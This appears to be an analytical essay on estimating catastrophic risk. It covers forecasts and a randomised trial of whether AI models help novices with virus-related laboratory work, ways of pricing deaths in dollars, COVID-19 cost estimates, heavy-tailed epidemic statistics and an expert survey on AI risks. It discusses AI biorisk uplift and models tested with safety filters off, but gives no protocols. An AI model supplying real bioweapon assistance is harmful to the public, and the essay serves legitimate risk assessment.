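GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different headline results from the full report's abstract. In the summary, the yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths a year. In the abstract, it rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional deaths. GovAI doesn't explain the difference. The summary presents its percentages as the author's own conclusion, but they equal the reviewers' medians. Its 10,000 deaths match neither Righetti's increase of 12,000 nor the reviewers' 6,000, so the summary may date from an earlier draft. The difference is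 tiny compared with the uncertainty, but anyone who quotes a figure should say which version it comes from.

The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. With the AI system, the six experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This mismatch can arise when the middle answer to each question comes from a different person, and it shows that a median of only six answers is weak evidence.

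### A test that AI passed early

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots.) The panel had 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 78% of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. The death threshold is ten times Righetti's, but the question also covers accidents, such as laboratory leaks.

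The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The panel then considered thirteen things AI might become able to do, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Assuming AI could do this, the median expert put the chance at 1.5%, five times as high. The superforecasters answered similarly.

Most of the panel expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and the research organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

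On a literal reading, the risk had therefore already risen to 1.5%. Later answers suggest that forecasters didn't believe this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe another survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran after August 2025. Its 77 respondents gave a median chance of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, even though o3 had matched the virologists months before. The respondents may have counted on AI companies' safeguards, and may also have doubted that a model's answers to written questions would help anyone in a laboratory.

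These respondents also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

### A laboratory trial of novices

Righetti's model assumes a trial in which AI clearly helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a real trial, run in the summer of 2025 with Righetti as one of the two senior researchers. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

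The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. Its results are compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of that range is about 17%, a gain of more than ten percentage points. So the trial can't quite exclude a gain as large as the one in Righetti's scenario, although its tasks were easier than those in the scenario. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

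Other measures suggest a modest benefit. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

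Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models frequently suggested incorrect materials for one of the core tasks, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Novices may know too little to recognise a wrong answer, an explanation Hong and colleagues suggest but didn't test. If so, trained biologists would be better at spotting the errors and asking the right questions, and AI may help them more than it helped these novices. The trial didn't include biologists, who in Righetti's model account for most of the risk without AI.

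Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide from anyone, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But they worked only four hours a day, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask an expert for help.

The trial gives little direct evidence about the models of 2026. Nearly all its results come from models available by mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. But the trial does show that a model can match top virologists on a written test without noticeably helping novices to finish the work. So until someone repeats the experiment with a newer model, its high test scores are weak evidence that novices could use it to cause harm.

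The trial surprised most forecasters. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Experts had expected AI to give novices practical help sooner than it did, although they had been slow to expect its success on a written test.

After respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. Respondents thought that laboratory skill matters, but a fivefold difference in success rates only roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk. They expected just 7% of AI users to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

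### Tacit skill and the rarity of intent

Before the trial, sceptics questioned the link between AI and bioterrorism. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, concluded that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods.

Sceptics often argue that better written instructions can't replace tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Experts told Righetti that new students can need months to carry out a procedure even under supervision. Others reply that much of the evidence for tacit skill comes from weapons programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory work has become simpler since then. People also vary greatly in talent, and an attack needs only one person who learns fast.

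The trial's results partly support both sides. More than nine in ten participants, with or without AI, failed to complete the core tasks, which supports the sceptics. But more than half of those without AI grew cells, a skill many people had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

Sceptics also argue that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons. Would-be killers have easier methods, and most terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible.

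This argument is weaker for people who act alone, because they have fewer allies to protect. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose in the 2010s from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen, so a low rate in the past doesn't guarantee a low rate next year. A widely publicised attempt might inspire others.

The model multiplies its terms, so expected deaths change in proportion to the estimate of intent. If people are a tenth as willing to attack as Righetti assumes, expected deaths fall from 14,000 to 1,400, and if they are ten times as willing, the number rises to about 140,000. His own ranges for the willingness of laboratory biologists and science graduates run from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times as much. Someone can therefore accept everything in the model about AI's effect on skill and still conclude that the danger is small.

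### If the models are free to download

A much higher estimate, from an online discussion, is that about 100,000 more people a year would die, on average, if developers released open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The baseline is a world where no such open-weight models exist and companies guard their own models well. The estimate is a personal judgement, given without a calculation.

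One reader compared the figure of 100,000 extra deaths a year with the historical average. Epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year from 1900 to 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year today. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that average by about 4%. The reader had little idea whether the figure was too high or too low, and the comparison can't resolve this because we can't infer from natural outbreaks how many people would use an AI model to start one.

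For the higher estimate of 100,000 deaths a year to be right at Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, an attack would have to succeed about every 25 years. His median estimate, with AI assistance and no safeguards, is one successful attack in about 95 years. Attacks would therefore have to succeed roughly four times as often as he estimates, or be four times as deadly. Still, the two estimates are closer than their headline numbers suggest. The higher one is eight times Righetti's median for the added deaths, but only about twice the rough mean of 50,000, and his interval for total deaths extends to 305,000.

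Righetti concludes that his AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since it adds thousands of expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at the value he puts on a life. Anterola and colleagues wanted to set a threshold that a regulator might one day enforce, but found the biological evidence too thin. Both positions are reasonable, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more can still justify precautions, but a company would have good grounds to dispute a legal limit based on it.

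More trials could show how much AI helps people in the laboratory, but not how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti expects that number to be harder to estimate than the others in the model. Government agencies may have secret intelligence that would help.

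## How deaths are turned into money

Comparing a pandemic with a cyberattack, or either one with the cost of preventing it, requires putting deaths and dollars on one scale. Righetti, for example, equated 12,000 added deaths a year with about $100 billion. Economists usually convert deaths into dollars using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the total people pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death avoided.

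### Where the value comes from

Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. On average, one fewer of them will die, and the group would pay:

**100,000 people × $100 = $10 million**

In this example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million. Nobody in the group knows whose death they are preventing. EPA warns that the figure isn't the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, since they might pay everything they own.

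*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) describes two ways researchers estimate the value of preventing a death. They ask people how much compensation they would want for a slightly higher risk of death, or they study how much extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,300 a year, the implied value is $13 million per death prevented. Neither method is very reliable, since survey respondents have no money at stake and workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are.

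American agencies use different figures for the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department raises the value as prices and real incomes grow. EPA has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). Righetti used the Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million. Multiplying that by 12,000 deaths gives $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion, lowering the value per death to about $8.3 million.

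At the Department of Transportation's value per death, the same deaths would come to $170 billion. Using a mean instead of a median changes the total more. Righetti's intervals imply a mean of very roughly 50,000 added deaths a year, which would come to about $440 billion even at his lower value.

Agencies also disagree about when to use such values. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. It said the dollar figures had made the benefits look more certain than they were, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Critics replied that a benefit with no dollar value counts as zero when compared with costs, although EPA denies that it places no value on health. Estimates of cyber losses that leave out deaths likewise count them as zero in such comparisons.

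### Counting years instead of lives

The standard method gives the death of an 85-year-old the same value as the death of a child. An alternative is to value the years of life lost. A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of one. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), by the American think tank IFP, uses the US health department's value of about $500,000 per QALY and discounts future years by 3% annually. By this method, losing ten years in fairly poor health (0.7 QALYs a year) counts as a loss of about $3 million, and a healthy child's loss of seventy years counts as nearly $15 million.

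The choice of method matters most when a disease mainly kills one age group. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so counting life-years lowers its estimated cost. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, so a similar disease would have a higher estimated cost than COVID-19 by this method, even with the same number of deaths.

Many people object to valuing old people's lives less, and valuing children's lives more has also proved controversial. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits, and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

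### Ten million deaths at different prices

At $13 million each, 10 million deaths would cost $130 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. The total can be this high because, as Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, income is a yearly amount, while the value of a life covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more.

The $130 trillion figure is still unrealistic, because most people couldn't pay their share of it. Ten million people are about one in every 800 alive, so at $13 million per life, removing that risk would be worth about $16,000 to each person. An average American could pay that with difficulty, but most people in the world earn less than that in a year.

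*The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016) adjusts for this by valuing a life at 70 to 160 times a country group's income per person. It uses lower multiples for poorer countries because people with very little money may have to spend a larger share of it on immediate needs, though the literature gives only weak guidance on the exact multiples. The paper also values younger people's lives more highly than older people's. The table shows the values its assumptions imply for a 35-year-old, along with the deaths it expects from influenza pandemics in an average year.

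| Countries | Income per person (2013 dollars) | Implied value of a life | Expected deaths a year | Yearly cost of those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $780 | $55,000 | 120,000 | $7 billion |
| Lower-middle-income | $2,300 | $230,000 | 390,000 | $100 billion |
| Upper-middle-income | $8,200 | $1.1 million | 180,000 | $200 billion |
| High-income | $41,000 | $6.6 million | 28,000 | $180 billion |
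| World | $11,000 | $680,000 (average) | 720,000 | $490 billion |

At the average value of $680,000 per death, 10 million deaths would cost $6.8 trillion rather than $130 trillion. The cost would be about $66 trillion if all the victims lived in high-income countries and about $550 billion if they all lived in low-income countries. Righetti applies an American value to an epidemic that could kill people anywhere. At the average value, his 12,000 added deaths would cost about $8 billion, far below the financial threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although they would still meet its threshold for deaths.

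The ethical objection is that, in the table, one death in a high-income country counts as much as 120 in a low-income one. High-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of the cost.

Placing a lower value on lives in poorer countries makes sense when the people at risk also pay for the protection. If the government of a poor country valued its citizens' lives at $13 million, it would spend money on rare pandemics that those citizens would rather spend on food, schools or more common diseases. But the argument fails if somebody else creates the risk or pays for the protection. If a company in a rich country releases an AI model that endangers people in a poor one, their inability to pay for safety is no reason for the company to protect them less.

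One solution is to value every death at the world average. The total stays at $490 billion, but the share borne by low- and lower-middle-income countries rises from 22% to 71%. Another solution is to report losses as a share of each country's own income. Fan and colleagues find an expected yearly loss of about 1.6% of income in lower-middle-income countries and 0.3% in high-income ones. For COVID-19, *Global health 2050* puts the welfare loss at 58% of a year's income in India, 42% in the United States and 11% in China. These shares show where a disaster hurts most relative to income, but setting a global budget also requires a total in dollars.

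### What COVID-19 cost the United States

Deaths are only part of what a pandemic costs. The best-known attempt to add up the rest is by two Harvard economists, Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*. They assumed that the United States would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021. The appendix by Cutler and Summers shows how they reach each part of their total:

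- Lost output comes to $7.6 trillion. Cutler and Summers compare the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts from January and July 2020 and add up the difference for every year to 2030. Only about 36% of the loss falls in 2020 and 2021.
- Deaths come to $4.4 trillion. Official data showed about 190,000 deaths from COVID-19 by late September 2020, and another year at 5,000 a week would bring the number to 450,000. Cutler and Summers add roughly 40% for other excess deaths to get 625,000, and value each at $7 million.
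- Lasting illness comes to $2.6 trillion. They expect 3.2 million people to survive severe disease and a third of them to have long-term complications, as happened with SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Using data on a chronic lung disease, they assume that each loses 35% of their quality of life, which they price at 35% of $7 million.
- Poorer mental health comes to $1.6 trillion. The share of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11% to 41%, or by about 79 million people. Cutler and Summers assume that each loses a fifth of one healthy year, and that a healthy year is worth $100,000.

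Some of these inputs are not directly comparable. The output loss is in 2012 dollars, so it would be larger in 2020 prices. Cutler and Summers describe the total as about 90% of a year's GDP, apparently because they also measure GDP in 2012 dollars, but it is about 77% of the $21 trillion that IFP gives for American GDP. The two mental health figures come from different surveys, which may explain some of the rise.

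The value of a healthy year matters more. At $100,000 a year, a life worth $7 million would have to contain 70 healthy years, but IFP estimates that people who died of COVID-19 had 10 to 14 years left to live. If Cutler and Summers had valued a healthy year at $500,000, as the health department does, their estimate of mental health costs would be $7.9 trillion, the largest of their four cost categories.

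IFP repeated the exercise in April 2022, using data on what had happened. Its range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion is centred on the same total, but the parts that make up that total are quite different.

| Part of the cost | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | IFP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Real costs of relief spending | Not counted | $1.0–1.9 trillion |
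| Lost schooling | Not counted | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
| Poorer mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Total | About $16 trillion | $10–22 trillion |

The economy recovered much faster than forecasters expected, but far more people died. IFP expected between 1.1 million and 1.4 million excess deaths by the end of the pandemic. Its estimate of the cost of those deaths overlaps with the earlier estimate only because IFP values the years of life lost, which works out at $3 million to $4.6 million per death. At the Department of Transportation's value for 2020, $11.6 million per death, 1.1 million deaths would cost nearly $13 trillion. The agreement on $16 trillion is therefore mostly a coincidence and gives little reason to trust the number.

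Cutler and Summers' total is about $26 million per death, nearly four times the value they put on a life. Applying that ratio to a disease that kills ten times as many people would overstate the cost, because some losses, such as those from closing schools, don't rise in proportion to deaths. Fan and colleagues estimate that lost income makes up about 40% of the combined cost of deaths and lost income in a moderate influenza pandemic, but only 12% in a severe one. For the worst pandemics, most of the estimated cost therefore depends on the value assigned to a life.

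### An average year of pandemics, and counting a loss twice

Cutler and Summers price one disaster, while Fan and colleagues calculate an expected annual loss from influenza pandemics. They assume a 2% yearly chance of a moderate pandemic that kills 2.5 people in 10,000, and a 1.6% chance of a severe one that kills 58 in 10,000. For the world's 2015 population of 7.35 billion, that averages about 720,000 deaths a year. They value these deaths at $490 billion and add $80 billion in lost income, for a total of $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of world income.

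Their 2017 article gives a total of about $500 billion, 16% of which is $80 billion of lost income. But the working paper reaches roughly that total from deaths alone. The article seems to treat the cost of the deaths as if it already included lost income, so it is clearer to quote $490 billion for deaths and $570 billion for both. Either figure could be too low. The simulation by Madhav and colleagues produces 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, which would cost $1.7 trillion at $680,000 each.

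Estimates can include both deaths and lost income, because survivors lose income too. According to World Bank research that Fan and colleagues cite, about 60% of the GDP lost in a pandemic like that of 1918 would come from people's efforts to avoid infection. Double counting arises with the output that the dead would have produced. Part of what people would pay to stay alive is for the things their future earnings would buy, so adding those earnings separately counts them twice.

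The possible error from this overlap is small in both studies. About four-fifths of the American deaths in Cutler and Summers' data were among people aged 65 or over. If each younger victim would have produced $150,000 a year for ten years, the overlap would be about $200 billion, less than 3% of the lost output. Fan and colleagues assume that severe pandemics kill mostly working-age adults, as in 1918, so the overlap could be larger in their study. But if 60% of the lost income comes from people avoiding infection, the overlap is at most the other 40%, or $32 billion of the $570 billion.

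Counting all relief payments as a cost could cause a much larger error. The American government set aside $4.6 trillion for relief, but most of it was cash transferred from future taxpayers to people who needed it then. These transfers didn't use up goods or labour, and much of the money replaced income already counted in the estimate of lost output. IFP therefore counts only the goods and services the government bought, plus the economic harm from the extra taxes.

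The cost of lost schooling can also overlap with lost output, because IFP prices lost schooling by its effect on the economy, and children who learn less will earn less as adults. IFP avoids most of the overlap by ending its estimate of lost output in 2024, before most of the affected pupils start work. A forecast that ran to 2050 might include the same loss twice. The health costs are harder to separate. IFP counts a person with anxiety, depression and an eating disorder three times, at $20,000 a year for each condition, and it may count some of those people again in its estimate for lasting illness.

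### Whether a value from small risks fits mass death

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017) says that the agency's policies generally bring "marginal changes in relatively small risks". A pandemic that kills one person in a hundred poses a much larger risk. At $13 million per life, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $130 to each person, but removing a 1-in-100 risk is worth $130,000, one and a half times American GDP per person.

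The main argument for a lower value is that people can't keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Someone who gives up $100 misses a few meals out, but someone who gives up half their income may lose their home. The amount people would pay therefore rises more slowly than the risk. Jones reports a 2020 estimate, made with two colleagues, that American society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% death rate. Multiplying that death rate by $10 million per life gives just over 50% at recent American incomes. Some of the difference may also reflect the age of the people COVID-19 killed.

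The problem is less serious for an expected annual loss, because before a pandemic starts, nobody faces a 1-in-100 risk of dying from it that year. Fan and colleagues' 720,000 expected deaths a year are about one for every 10,000 people, and Righetti's 12,000 added deaths are about 1.5 per million. The usual value is meant for risks this small, even though the deaths would come all at once. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what people would pay to make a pandemic slightly less likely, though not to the total harm if one happens.

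There are also good arguments for a higher value. People deciding how much to pay for their own safety may not consider the effects of many people dying together. Children lose both parents, hospitals lose their nurses, and survivors may lose trust in their government. People also care about strangers. The EPA Science Advisory Board accepts that people may pay a different amount to reduce everyone's risk than to reduce only their own household's, but says the evidence is too limited to adjust for this.

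Fan and colleagues leave out fear, which also matters, and the suffering of people who fall ill and recover. Ideally, as EPA (2024) explains, analysts would use estimates specific to the people a policy protects and the type of risk it reduces. In practice they have to borrow existing estimates, so the value placed on a death in a deliberate epidemic may come from studies of dangerous jobs.

The value placed on a death also depends on whether people are asked what they would pay to avoid a risk or what they would accept to bear it. Their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for, and if the risk is large enough, no payment might be sufficient. Asking what they would accept seems fairer when a company's product creates the danger, because the people at risk never agreed to it.

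## Why rare, extreme events dominate the average, and how far experts disagree

People who agree on the value of a life could still disagree widely about the expected annual loss, because much of it may come from disasters larger than any on record. Larger disasters are rarer, but in some fields their probability falls so slowly with size that a few very large ones account for most of the average loss. Statisticians call this slow decline a *heavy tail*.

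### The arithmetic of a power law

The simplest heavy tail is a power law, which gives the probability that an event is larger than some size x:

**P(X > x) = (L / x)^α**

Here L is the size of the smallest event counted, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large events become rare. With α = 0.7, an event ten times as large is about a fifth as likely. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the range below it. If losses had no upper limit, the additions would keep growing and the average would be infinite. At α = 1, every range would add the same amount, and the average would still be infinite. The additions shrink fast enough to give a finite average only when α is above 1.

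*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that death tolls from contagion can have an undefined average even when growth rates vary only within ordinary limits, because growth compounds. For example, if an outbreak of any size has a one-in-five chance of becoming ten times as large, its final toll follows a power law with α = 0.7.

Real losses do have a limit, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. Suppose that α is 0.7, the smallest event kills 10,000 people, and no event can kill more than H = 8 billion. The share of expected deaths that comes from events larger than x is then:

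**share = (H^0.3 − x^0.3) / (H^0.3 − L^0.3)**

For x = 10 million, the share of expected deaths is (935 − 126) / (935 − 16), or 88%, though only about one event in 127 is that large. The median event kills 27,000 people, but the average is 1.35 million. If a historian had a record of 72 events from this distribution, there would be a 57% chance that none had killed more than 10 million people. The historian's average would then leave out the events that account for 88% of expected deaths.

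The table shows how the results change with α, keeping the same minimum and limit.

| α | Share of events that kill more than 10 million | Share of expected deaths from those events | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% | 8.9 million |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 88% | 1.35 million |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 66% | 260,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | 33% | 82,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 3% | 30,000 |

The average changes 300-fold between the top and bottom rows. When α is below 1, it also depends on the limit. At α = 0.7, events that kill more than a billion people account for 47% of the expected deaths, and lowering the limit from 8 billion to 800 million halves the average. Most people would find it hard to say which limit is right, because they have no experience of an event close to either size.

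The simulation by Madhav and colleagues has a much thinner tail than this example. Pandemics that kill more than 200 million people account for nearly a fifth of its expected deaths, compared with 68% in the example.

### Fitting a tail to real disasters

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They estimated a tail exponent (α) of about 0.62 from the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. An exponent that low implies an infinite average if the number of possible victims is unlimited.

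Because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, they stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population lies at infinity, fit the tail on that scale, and convert the result back. This raises the average toll from 4.9 million to 7 million. The increase may be too small, because their average of 20.1 million for the largest epidemics seems to use a scale parameter that describes all 72, and they then apply that average only to the third of the list above the threshold. Using the parameter for the largest epidemics in the same formula gives an average of about 57 million for that third, and near 20 million for all 72.

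The exponent α is also less certain than the paper suggests when it concludes that pandemics are "extremely fat-tailed". The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values above 1, where the average is finite. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of bad historical data by randomly changing each toll by up to 20%, and α stayed below 1, but this test doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

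Corral (2020), in *Scientific Comment on "Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases"*, reanalysed the same list and found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average, could explain it equally well. The 72 artificial epidemics he drew from a lognormal looked just like the real ones on the tests Cirillo and Taleb had used. He also found that the exponent α depends on the threshold at which the tail starts, and is 0.344 for a threshold of 33,000 deaths. In the worked example above, that value gives an average of 39 million deaths per event, compared with 2.8 million for an α of 0.62.

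This dispute matters less for budgets than it seems to, because the largest epidemics dominate the average whichever curve is right. Corral's lognormal has a finite average of about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people. Without those impossible events, the average is about 11 million, and epidemics that kill more than 10 million people account for 95% of it.

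Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, studied four centuries of epidemics and also found a tail that declines like a power law. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so their exponent isn't directly comparable with one for total deaths. They also found that the frequency of epidemics had changed greatly over time, so even if we knew the exact distribution of epidemic sizes, we couldn't predict from it how many epidemics to expect next century.

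Researchers disagree in similar ways about cyberattacks. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found an α of about 0.7 for the number of identities stolen in a data breach. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the largest breaches were becoming relatively more common. But *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted a lognormal distribution to American breaches and found no growth in their size. All three studies count records rather than dollars. A breach of 100 million records probably doesn't cost a thousand times as much as a breach of 100,000, so the distribution of financial losses may have a thinner tail. There have been too few destructive worms to fit any curve to them.

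Cirillo and Taleb argue that planners should concentrate on extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest sea level rather than the average. To answer the objection that the world has changed, they rescale old epidemics to today's population. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 3.7% of the people alive at the time, equivalent to 283 million now. But as with the 1918 influenza, rescaling ignores changes in medicine and travel. Historians have also probably missed many small ancient epidemics, which makes large ones look more common than they were. Extending these curves beyond the data is even less reliable for deliberate attacks, because the list consists of natural outbreaks.

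### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail would justify unlimited spending. This result, the *dismal theorem*, combines a fat tail with the idea that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every tenfold fall in people's income makes them ten times worse off, and that each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the last. Each further fall then adds five times as much expected harm as the one before, so the total is infinite. If each further fall were instead a hundred times less likely than the last, it would add only a tenth as much expected harm, and the total would be finite. A limit on the number of deaths wouldn't make the infinite total finite, because in this model harm grows without limit as income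 approaches zero.

Weitzman argued that we should expect a fat tail because we have too little data. Even if losses followed a bell curve, we would have to estimate its width from a few observations. Extreme losses become more likely once we allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks, and more data of the ordinary kind never quite removes that chance. To avoid recommending infinite spending, Weitzman put a limit on the value of avoiding the worst outcome, rather like a value of a statistical life for all of civilisation. The answer depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to choose.

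Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be very fat, the harm must grow without limit as income approaches zero, and society must be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. He had earlier pointed out that the second condition has an absurd consequence. People would have to pay trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid that had any chance, however tiny, of wiping out humanity.

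Nordhaus is surely right that the theorem can't be used to set a budget, because several dangers might have fat tails and society can't spend everything it has on each of them. But Weitzman's more modest claim, that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on assumptions about events nobody has observed, still holds. Nordhaus's third condition also seems closer to being met for an epidemic than for climate change, because governments can adjust climate policy over decades, whereas a contagious disease can spread around the world within weeks.

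### What 272 experts said

Past events can't show how likely the worst catastrophes are, so researchers often ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

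For each of 24 AI risks, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks if organisations and governments took no additional measures, with a 95% interval from 15% to 27.5%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the average fell to 12%. "Dangerous capabilities", an overlapping category that includes harm nobody intended, had almost the same figures. The survey didn't specify the measures, so we can't attribute the drop to any particular policy.

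A respondent could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. More than 1 million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion of financial loss, or the worst level in any of eight other kinds of harm, such as a total surveillance state. At the average value of $680,000 per death implied by the work of Fan and colleagues, 1 million deaths would cost $680 billion, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* blurred this distinction by opening with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the full definition further down. CFO Dive reported odds of 10%, but Saeri and colleagues used that level to compare the risks, not as their estimate for any one of them.

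The severity scale also doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. In a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because estimates of existing damage, including GovAI's yearly total for cybercrime, already exceeded $10 billion. This suggests that accumulated losses may count. If AI added 10% to the $200 billion a year that cybercrime costs businesses and public bodies, the extra losses would reach $100 billion in five years without one large attack.

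The researchers recruited respondents through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 826 people invited directly or by referral, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Respondents rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 of them claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

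A specialist in AI-enabled weapons should know more about them than a specialist in privacy. But people who are worried about a risk are more likely to study it, and more likely to answer a survey about it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks.

### Why the survey and the models don't match

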